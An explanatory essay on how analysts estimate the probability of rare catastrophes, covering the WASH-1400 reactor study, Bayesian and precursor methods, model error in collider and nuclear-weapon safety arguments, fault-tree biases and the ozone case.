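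The final version, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about four million dollars. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Reactors of the kind it studied had by then run for some 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could only establish a rate below about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The model's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the whole difference depended on the fault trees and event trees being right.

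"Without a melt" was true only of large commercial water-cooled reactors in the United States. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) lists earlier accidents in other kinds of reactor, including a research reactor at Simi Valley, California, in 1959, the Fermi 1 demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, and a power reactor at Chapelcross in Scotland in 1967. Fermi 1 was a breeder reactor, which makes new fuel as it runs, and it used liquid sodium as its coolant instead of water. Engineers in 1975 could reasonably leave these cases out of a failure rate for water-cooled reactors, but they could not say that reactor fuel had never melted by accident.

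The most useful finding of Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study was that small leaks, human error and shared causes of failure posed more risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, on which regulators had concentrated. After a large break, the pressure falls and automatic pumps can pour in large volumes of water. A small leak leaves the pressure high, so the reactor needs different pumps and depends more on its operators.

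The executive summary, the only part most readers saw, presented the totals with too much confidence. It compared reactor accidents with air crashes, for which there were good statistics, and stated that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margin of error was "greatly understated". The study's executive summary had given a margin of a factor of five in either direction for its accident probabilities.

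The reviewers found that the team had handled shared causes poorly and missed some accident sequences, which probably made its estimate too low. They also found that the team had given operators too little credit for improvising, which would have made the estimate too high. In 1975, for example, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged more than 1,600 cables, and the operators still shut the reactor down safely after emergency repairs. Nobody knew how to weigh these errors against one another. The reviewers also pointed out that no analyst can list every possible sequence, so the most anyone can show is that the missing ones probably add little to the risk.

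They nevertheless called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the chance of a meltdown was well below the limit set by experience. Whether the method can show this is the central question about WASH-1400, because the report put the chance far below that limit.

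The nuclear industry's analysts were more favourable. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the estimate was most likely 12 times too high, which would make the true figure about 1 in 240,000, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Although the two reviews disagreed about the total, both found it much less certain than the executive summary implied.

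In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. On 28 March the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. Bartel describes the sequence:

1. Pumps in the secondary cooling system failed, and the reactor shut down.
2. The backup pumps did not deliver water, because of an earlier maintenance mistake.
3. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should. It then stuck open and let coolant escape.
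4. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed.
5. Operators misread the situation and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.
6. The core lost too much water, and part of the fuel melted.

The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak that human error made worse, the kind of accident WASH-1400 had emphasised. WASH-1400 did not list the actual sequence, however. Its model did not include an operator turning off a needed pump after misreading a meter, and the reactor it modelled was similar to Three Mile Island's but had a different design and different steam generators. It correctly predicted that the containment building would hold most of the radioactive material.

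WASH-1400 deserves some credit for anticipating the accident at Three Mile Island, because its emphasis on small leaks was a real finding that contradicted what most regulators believed. The credit is limited because "a small leak plus human error" is a broad category, and a study that lists thousands of sequences will resemble almost any later accident in some respect. Regulators could have used the finding, but six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation still neglected small leaks and human error.

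### Testing 1 in 20,000 against the record

Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years at US water-cooled reactors. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 3,840 / 20,000 = 0.19 accidents, and the Poisson model gives a chance of 1 − e^(−0.19), or about 17%, of at least one. The record is therefore only weak evidence against that estimate. It is much stronger evidence against the industry's suggested 1 in 240,000, which gives a 1.6% chance, and the older belief in 1 in a million, which gives 0.4%.

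This test is somewhat generous to WASH-1400, because most of those reactor-years came after owners had improved their plants in response to Three Mile Island. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) gives figures which imply that US reactors had run for only about 860 reactor-years by the end of 1979. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of an accident by then was about 4%. But stopping the count just after an accident is unfair, because it makes any record look worse. The US evidence somewhat favours a rate higher than 1 in 20,000 but does not rule that figure out.

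The world record looks much worse. In about 15,400 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 20,000 would produce 0.8 accidents on average. The actual number depends on what we count:

| Accidents counted | Number | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | 6 | About 0.02% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 0.8% |
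| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one | 3 | 4% |
| Three Mile Island and Fukushima as one | 2 | 18% |

The first chance is misleadingly small, because the Poisson model assumes independent events, but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting all three is correct for estimating the average number of damaged reactors per year, but they are not three separate pieces of evidence. The last two chances are slightly too high, because the calculation leaves out some accidents but keeps the reactor-years of similar reactors.

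Analysts can also agree on the number of accidents but disagree about which ones to count. Rose and Sweeting count four in 14,766 reactor-years, including Chapelcross but not Fermi 1, which gives a rate of 1 in 3,700 reactor-years. The 95% interval runs from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442, so the estimate of 1 in 20,000 falls outside it.

WASH-1400 should be judged against the US reactors it covered, not the world's reactors. Rasmussen's team studied two US plants, one with a pressurised water reactor and one with a boiling water reactor, and applied the results to US reactors of those types. WASH-1400 warns against multiplying its figure by 1,000 to predict accidents in the United States in 2000, because later reactors would be different. The team never considered Chernobyl's Soviet design or Fermi 1's sodium-cooled design.

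This defence is weaker for Fukushima, because the damaged units were boiling water reactors. An earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami then disabled the emergency supply. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes added very little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced. The conclusion may have been right for the two US sites but badly wrong for the coast of Japan.

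### Whether past accidents apply to present reactors

After Fukushima, critics of the NRC complained that its models gave much lower accident rates than the world record did. Siu and colleagues reply that dividing the world's accidents by its reactor-years gives a rate for a particular plant only if all reactors are exchangeable. But reactors differ in design, site and operating rules, and owners have made many changes since the early accidents.

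The models' results vary widely between plants, with recent estimates for 61 US reactors ranging from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The average is about 1 in 20,000, the same as in WASH-1400. Siu and colleagues consider this largely a coincidence, because the older study did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or from fires inside the plant.

The reply is right about Chernobyl, but if reactors are too different for accidents at some to count against the models of others, almost no accident can show that a model's total is wrong. Wheatley and colleagues defend pooling by pointing out that most reactors now running belong to the same generation, come from a few manufacturers and face similar dangers. Each major accident also had forerunners at other plants, which would be surprising if every reactor were unique. Even Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap between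 world statistics and the models should prompt analysts to re-examine their methods.

The regulator's argument requires that reactors have become safer over time, and there is modest evidence that they have. Rose and Sweeting analysed two lists of accidents and lesser incidents. In the longer list, the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, but the shorter one showed no clear improvement.

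The critics also complain that a model leaves out accidents nobody thought of. Those accidents carry some risk, so the model's total has to be raised to account for the chance that it is incomplete. Siu and colleagues agree that analysts usually don't quantify this chance. The uncertainty ranges that analysts publish mostly reflect doubt about failure rates within the model.

Analysts had mostly identified the broad categories of accident, such as leaks and power failures, but WASH-1400 seems to have missed important sequences. Although Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said four decades later that it had missed none, it dealt only with reactors running at full power. A French study later found that the risk during shutdown and low-power operation could be comparable to the risk at full power. Wheatley and colleagues report that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of the significant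 near-accidents at US plants between 2000 and 2010. Analysts assign probabilities to specific sequences, and a list that includes a category may still omit its most dangerous sequence.

### How near-accidents and Bayesian updating combine the two methods

A *precursor* is an event that completes part of the chain leading to core damage, but not all of it. The tsunami that destroyed Fukushima Daiichi also flooded a neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini. One of Daini's four outside power lines survived, its operators kept control, and no core was damaged. A record of accidents would omit this precursor, although the plant came very close to a meltdown.

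To use precursors, an analyst asks how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. The estimated accident rate is

rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / T

where each p is the chance that one precursor would have gone on to core damage, and T is the number of reactor-years. Suppose a group of reactors has run for 1,000 reactor-years with no core damage but with 20 precursors. If 15 of them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an accident and five had a 1 in 100 chance, the sum is 0.065. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 1 in 15,000 per reactor-year. The rule of three alone could only have set a limit of 1 in 333.

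The method combines the number of recorded precursors with a modelled chance that each would have become worse. An early precursor study of US reactors estimated a rate of about 1 in 430 per reactor-year for 1969–1979, more than 40 times higher than in WASH-1400. Wheatley and colleagues later found that the risk fell sharply after Three Mile Island. They estimate a rate of about 1 in 17,000 from 1980 onwards, close to what current models give. This estimate supports the regulator better than the absence of US meltdowns since 1979 does, because 3,440 reactor-years without a meltdown are compatible with any rate below about 1 in 1,150.

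Precursor analysis can also underestimate the risk from kinds of events that have not yet occurred. Its estimate for Japan, South Korea and India together is about 1 in 7,000 without the events at the two Fukushima plants and about 1 in 740 with them. An analyst who relied on precursors before March 2011 would have missed most of that risk, because no comparable tsunami had struck a reactor. The method also takes its probabilities from a model, so an error in the model can make a dangerous event look harmless. Treating incidents with AI systems as precursors would first require a credible model of what might follow them.

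*Bayesian updating* is a more general way to combine a model with a record. The analyst starts with a *prior*, a range of possible rates weighted by how plausible each seemed before the new evidence, and then uses that evidence to revise the weights. In 1979 George Apostolakis and Ali Mosleh applied this method to core melts, with expert opinion as the prior and operating experience as the evidence. Apostolakis later became an NRC commissioner and started the project that led to Siu's report.

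For a Poisson process the arithmetic can be very simple. The analyst can express the prior as if it were a record of a accidents in b reactor-years. After k real accidents in T reactor-years, the revised average rate is

(a + k) / (b + T)

Every case in the table starts from the model's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and updates it with the US record of one accident in 3,840 reactor-years. The cases differ only in how confident the analyst is in the model.

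| Confidence in the model | Prior expressed as a record | Revised rate |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 accidents in 200,000 reactor-years | 1 in 18,500 |
| Moderate | 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in 11,900 |
| Low | 0.1 accidents in 2,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,300 |

This is why the Lewis reviewers' criticism of the error bounds mattered even though they proposed no better estimate. After Three Mile Island, an analyst who believed the narrow bounds in WASH-1400 would barely have changed their risk estimate, while one who accepted the reviewers' criticism would have concluded that the risk was probably several times higher.

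Siu and colleagues also made an estimate from the US record alone, giving the model no weight. Its average is about 1 in 3,300, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The choice of prior matters even more when there have been no events. No US reactor has had a large early release, meaning an escape of radioactive material big and fast enough to harm people before they can leave. Even after updating on that record, the 90% range for the rate of such releases runs from 1 in 500 million to 1 in 10,000, and Siu and colleagues warn that the lower end is especially sensitive to mathematical assumptions.

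### Why the weaknesses were more reliable than the totals

WASH-1400 helped engineers find specific problems even where its probabilities were doubtful. In the pressurised water reactor it studied, the largest contributor to meltdown risk was a problem with a check valve, which is supposed to let water flow in only one direction. The owners of the affected reactors had dealt with this by 1978. The study also drew attention to the loss of all alternating-current power, which the NRC did not require plants to withstand until 1988. The tsunami at Fukushima led to meltdowns by causing such a loss. As at Three Mile Island, the study had identified the weakness but had not predicted what would expose it.

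A model can be less complete when it is used to compare risks than when it is used to estimate total risk. If an engineer calculates the risk before and after adding a pump, leaving out accidents that the pump cannot affect doesn't change the difference, though it does affect both totals. Siu and colleagues similarly write that the estimated difference in risk from a proposed change to a plant is less sensitive to many of the uncertainties than the estimate of risk before or after the change.

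A ranking can still be wrong if it omits the path that contributes most to the risk. In the invented reactor, an analyst who forgot that operators might switch off the pumps would have recommended better pumps. Early analysts made this kind of mistake when they neglected fires and shutdown periods. A list of weaknesses is therefore most useful for choosing measures that cost little compared with the harm, or that protect against several paths at once. In 1978, for example, someone who doubted the figure of 1 in 20,000 could still see that operators should practise for small leaks.

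## The chance that a mechanistic argument is wrong

When an engineer calculates that an accident has a one in a million chance, the figure holds only if the calculation contains no serious mistake. Reactor analysts usually left the chance of such a mistake out of their published ranges. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that includes it. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and A that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

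P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. P(X|not A) is the probability if the argument is flawed. *Model error* is the possibility that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong or incomplete, and its probability is P(not A).

### How model error changes very low and very high estimates

Suppose a report argues that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but perhaps one in a thousand arguments that look this solid has a serious flaw. If this one is seriously flawed, we would put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand.

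- **Sound argument:** 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or about 1 in a billion.
- **Flawed argument:** 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A smaller figure in the report would barely lower the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at a particle collider. If the report's figure were that small, the same two chances of one in a thousand would still give a total of one in a million.

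Ord and his co-authors think one in a thousand is a rather optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in top journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. When hospital staff give a drug, they get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common. When they gave odds of a million to one or more that they were right, they were right 90% of the time. Physicists checking one another's work surely do better than this, but nobody has measured how much better.

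P(X|not A) is harder to estimate, and much of the disagreement about using the formula is about its value. A flaw in an argument for safety does not show that there is danger. If an engineer finds an error in the proof that a bridge will stand, the chance of collapse goes back to roughly what it was without the proof, which for most bridges is low. The estimate of P(X|not A) therefore has to come from other evidence, such as a base rate or a different argument.

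Critics object that the formula could forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This argument is convincing for pencils but weaker for a new experiment, where people can at least describe how doing the experiment might cause harm and usually can't describe how not doing it might.

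The formula also lowers alarming estimates. Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of disaster, we give it an even chance of being sound, and without it we would put the chance of disaster at 1%. The overall chance is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 46%. If we give the argument only a 10% chance of being sound, the overall chance is about 10%.

Doubt therefore affects low and high estimates differently. A one in a thousand chance of a flaw multiplied the low estimate by a thousand, but it would barely change the 90%. Reducing the 90% to one in a million requires being almost certain that the argument fails. Such confidence may be reasonable, because people can easily invent alarming arguments, and a long, speculative one may have far less than a one in ten chance of being sound.

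### Two predictions about nuclear weapons

Ord and colleagues distinguish flaws in the theory, in the model and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. A model is flawed when the theory is adequate but the analyst leaves out something that matters in the case at hand. A calculation error caused the loss of a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

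Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the heat of a bomb could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk. Calculations before the test in July 1945 persuaded the physicists that such a reaction could not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the argument in a 1946 report.

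Their argument compares the rate at which fusing nitrogen releases energy with the rate at which hot air loses it as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. The three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react with one another far more readily than measurements of neutrons striking nitrogen suggested. The losses were still larger than the gains. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures, and a further effect would drain energy from any very large fireball. Even so, they ended the report by recommending more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

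Pessimistic assumptions protect against wrong values in a model, but much less against processes the model leaves out, which is why Ord and colleagues consider conservative estimates insufficient. Later nuclear explosions in the atmosphere were consistent with the conclusion, but they are weak evidence that the reasoning was reliable, because a careless argument for the same conclusion would have passed the same test.

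The same laboratory made a much worse prediction eight years later. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, it detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One of the crew died.

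Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the usual explanation for Castle Bravo's yield is false. According to that explanation, the designers overlooked a reaction. Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, and they supposedly did not realise that fast neutrons would split it and produce tritium, which fuses easily. Ord and colleagues give this explanation and present Castle Bravo as a failure of the model. However, modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and physicists at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. The designers may have incorrectly modelled how materials behave at extreme pressure, but Bates and Chadwick think the real reason may never be fully understood.

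Castle Bravo still shows that experts in a hard science, with a lot at stake, can be wrong by more than a factor of two. It also shows how long people can accept a plausible but wrong mechanism. The lithium story appeared in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own documents, and it was consistent with the designers' poor data on the reaction. Ord and colleagues had allowed for their own mistakes by calculating that even someone 90% sure their method was wrong should raise a report's estimated probability from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Their mistake about lithium does not affect the formula.

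### Colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until nothing else was left of the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that the physicist Frank Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", and that his comment brought a surge of press enquiries. The laboratory asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a review.

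Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that four conditions would all have to hold:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to matter.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
- The lump has a negative charge, so that it attracts nuclei instead of repelling them.

They considered each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. The theory is well established but hard to apply to complicated systems, so they trusted it only where it gave a safety margin of many orders of magnitude.

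Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, also provide a natural record of collisions between heavy nuclei. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron nuclei on the Moon's surface at high energy about 10²⁸ times in five billion years, while RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. The Moon has survived all of these impacts, but it would no longer exist in its present form if such collisions readily made dangerous strangelets.

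This record is useful only if the two kinds of collision are exchangeable, and they differ in two respects. Gold is far rarer than iron in cosmic rays. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the debris also keeps moving fast and might break up before it settles, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999) therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in new stars and convert them, which would look like a supernova. Each galaxy has only a few supernovas per thousand years, and they used this rate to derive a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC.

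This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a small fraction of a second would not reach a star but might last long enough to do harm at Brookhaven. Dar's group conceded that someone can always invent a special hypothesis that defeats such a safety argument. Ord and colleagues add that the derivation has about 30 steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the derived risk.

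Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that survivorship bias affects the evidence from Earth's survival. They relied instead on objects whose destruction would have left us alive to notice, such as the other planets and very old stars. That does not work for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the collapse would spread at the speed of light and nobody could see it coming. For this case they used Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them, but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such catastrophes destroy a given planet less than once in a billion years. They combined this rate with the claim in Jaffe's review that natural collisions would trigger a catastrophe at least a thousand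 times as often as a collider, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

The physicist Adrian Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, disputed both steps. He argued that a danger that can destroy a planet only after the planet exists threatens both old and young planets, so we can learn nothing about it from when Earth formed. This objection is right about asteroids and strangelets but weaker for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region of space whether or not it yet contained a planet. Kent also noted that on the most cautious assumptions in Jaffe's review, the factor is ten, not a thousand. In their longer version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier draft.

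The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a different fear, that it would make microscopic black holes that swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with three arguments, each of which is needed only if the one before it fails:

1. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once.
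2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. Earth would then have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays make, and Earth is still here.
3. If they were stable and neutral, those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through Earth, but the much denser white dwarf stars would stop them. Any black hole that could consume Earth quickly would consume a white dwarf faster still, and astronomers observe white dwarfs that are billions of years old.

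Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume the chance was that low.

Perhaps the best reply, from Jaffe's review of RHIC, is that the assumptions that defeat the cosmic-ray arguments do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely to form. Even if the lunar argument fails because only gold collisions can produce strangelets, a dangerous one still requires the four unlikely conditions. Similarly, a collider can produce black holes only if gravity is unusually strong at short distances. This is a substantive reason to put P(X|not A) far below 0.15%, but it does not give a specific value, and a theorist's sense of what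 is unlikely could be mistaken.

### Vivid stories and missing branches

Lists of conditions like Jaffe's are useful partly because people are bad at judging chains of events without one. Suppose one person predicts that a dam will fail next year, and another predicts that a storm will block its spillway with fallen trees, the water will rise over the top, and the dam will fail next year. The second prediction can't be more likely, because the first comes true whenever the second does. Yet many people think it is more likely because it explains how the dam would fail, a mistake psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. The remedy is to estimate the chance of each step, given the ones before, and multiply. Five steps that each have an 80% chance have only a 33% chance of all happening.

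The opposite mistake is to neglect causes that nobody has listed. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave students a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some students, and later some professional mechanics, received diagrams with three of the named branches missing. If they had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved the whole share of those branches to "all other problems".

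| Group | People | Branches removed | Share given to "other" | Share if they had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 93 | None | 8% | – |
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14% | 47% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics | 13 | None | 6% | – |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 22% | 44% |

Slovic and colleagues later wrote that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16%. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

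In the experiment, people's estimates depended on which causes someone else had written down, but nobody compared the estimates with real breakdowns, so we don't know which were correct. The participants may also have had a sensible reason for their answers, since a person who trusts whoever drew a diagram will assume that it includes the main causes. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested credibility as an explanation, along with how easily people recall causes and how ambiguous the branches are. A follow-up by Fischhoff's group had a more worrying result for risk analysis, because people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car less likely to fail at all.

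Someone who reads a detailed story about one route to a disaster may overestimate the chance of that route and still underestimate the overall chance of the disaster, because the story distracts them from other routes.

### Why multiplying steps can understate a risk

Multiplying probabilities corrects the conjunction fallacy, but it can easily overcorrect when the events share a cause. Suppose a basement floods only when its barrier, pump and alarm all fail, and each fails on 10% of stormy nights. If the failures are independent, all three happen on one stormy night in 1,000. But if all three devices run on mains electricity, and power cuts cause half of each device's failures, then a power cut disables all three on 5% of stormy nights. The basement therefore floods on about one stormy night in 20, which is 50 times the rate found by multiplying, even though the failure rate for each device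 was correct.

Steps can also be correlated because they all depend on something the analyst is unsure of. Imagine a forecast with five steps, each with a 50% chance, where every step will happen if a certain theory is true and none will if it is false. Multiplying the five chances gives about 3%, but the chance that all five steps happen is 50%. An analyst can avoid this error by asking how likely each step is given that the earlier ones have happened. This is hard to do sincerely for a step that seems far-fetched today.

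A causal chain describes only one route to an outcome, so showing that the chain is improbable does not show that the outcome is. If there are ten independent routes with a 1% chance each, the outcome has an almost 10% chance.

The way an analyst divides up a problem can determine the answer. An analyst who never rates a step above 99% can split any event into 100 steps and conclude that it has at most a 37% chance. Listing 100 independent routes to the same event, and never rating a route below 1%, leads to the conclusion that it has at least a 63% chance. Both kinds of list appear in arguments about AI takeover.

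### What makes a mechanism more trustworthy

Testing the individual links in a mechanistic argument helps most when the analyst also knows how much each link matters. In July 1954 a Los Alamos physicist used existing data to estimate how readily fast neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7. The estimate was 325 millibarns (the unit physicists use for such reaction rates), and a measurement later that year gave about 300. The link was now well tested, but Bates and Chadwick found that the reaction contributed little to the yield of Castle Bravo. Good evidence that the reaction can happen had made a wrong account of the whole explosion more believable.

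Independent derivations protect against mistakes that one team would not notice. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Livermore's calculation was such a check because it used different software, though two laboratories may still rely on the same measurements. Repeating a conclusion adds no protection, as the many retellings of the lithium story show. Ord and colleagues also recommend a "red team" that tries to prove the danger is real while another team assesses it objectively, because people who hope for a particular answer tend to find it.

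The more easily a prediction could have failed, the more its success supports the model behind it. A model of rare disasters often implies something about smaller, more common events, which analysts can check against what happens. Reactor analysts could do this with pump failures and near-accidents. If a mechanism implies nothing observable short of the catastrophe, analysts can't gain confidence in it this way, however carefully they have reasoned about it.

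A natural experiment is rarer and can be more informative than the rest, because it tests the whole chain at once, including steps nobody has thought of. The Moon's survival counts against every way iron collisions could make a dangerous strangelet there, whether or not a physicist has described it. But judging how closely the natural event resembles the human activity requires a mechanistic argument of its own, and the judgement may need repeating when the technology changes. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) redid the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC, and had to consider new ways such black holes might form in space.

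## Precautions taken before the first event, and false alarms

People have sometimes taken precautions against a harm nobody had yet seen because a mechanistic argument persuaded them that it could happen. Some of the warnings were right and others were wrong, but the outcome alone doesn't show whether a decision was reasonable. It is fairer to judge each decision by the evidence available at the time.

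### Ozone

In the early 1970s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in aerosol cans and refrigerators because these gases react with almost nothing. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that this stability made CFCs a danger to the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Their argument had four steps:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs. They barely dissolve in rain, and the sunlight that reaches the ground passes through them.
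2. Over decades they drift up to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where stronger ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms.
3. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The product meets a loose oxygen atom and gives the chlorine back: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine can then destroy more ozone.

There was good evidence for parts of this chain. The amount of CFCs in the lower atmosphere roughly matched the total ever manufactured, as the first step implied, and chemists had measured the speed of the main reactions in laboratories. But nobody had observed a loss of ozone. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would build up to 10 to 30 times their existing level if production stayed constant. Because the gases rise slowly, any damage would keep growing for some time after people stopped releasing them, so waiting to measure a loss would have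 meant accepting a larger one.

The first precautions were cheap. SC Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1975, although one industry executive urged the company to wait for a longer study. The consumer-safety regulator CPSC concluded from the information then available that some propellants posed an unreasonable risk. In March 1978, it joined two other US agencies in banning CFC propellants except in essential uses. When the phaseout began that October, EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) told consumers that they might not notice any difference, because many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. According to the Federal Register (1993), aerosols had accounted for more than half of US CFC consumption, and the ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%.

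The aerosol ban was reasonable on the evidence available in 1978, even though estimates of the eventual damage kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the long-run loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, 16% in 1979 and 2–4% in 1984. Pressure to restrict other uses of CFCs fell as the estimates did, and by the mid-1980s those uses had brought world CFC production back close to its earlier peak.

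In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third in about a decade. No model had predicted this. In the cold polar winter, thin clouds form in the ozone layer, and reactions on the surfaces of their particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight splits in spring. Molina and Rowland had modelled only reactions between gases. They had stated in 1974 that almost nothing was known about reactions between chlorine and particles, but they could not tell how much this gap mattered.

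The theory correctly predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone, but it missed the process that made the hole, so the official estimates were far too low for Antarctica. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that industry might have chosen bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone about fifty times as efficiently as chlorine, so a severe hole might have opened before anyone understood the chemistry.

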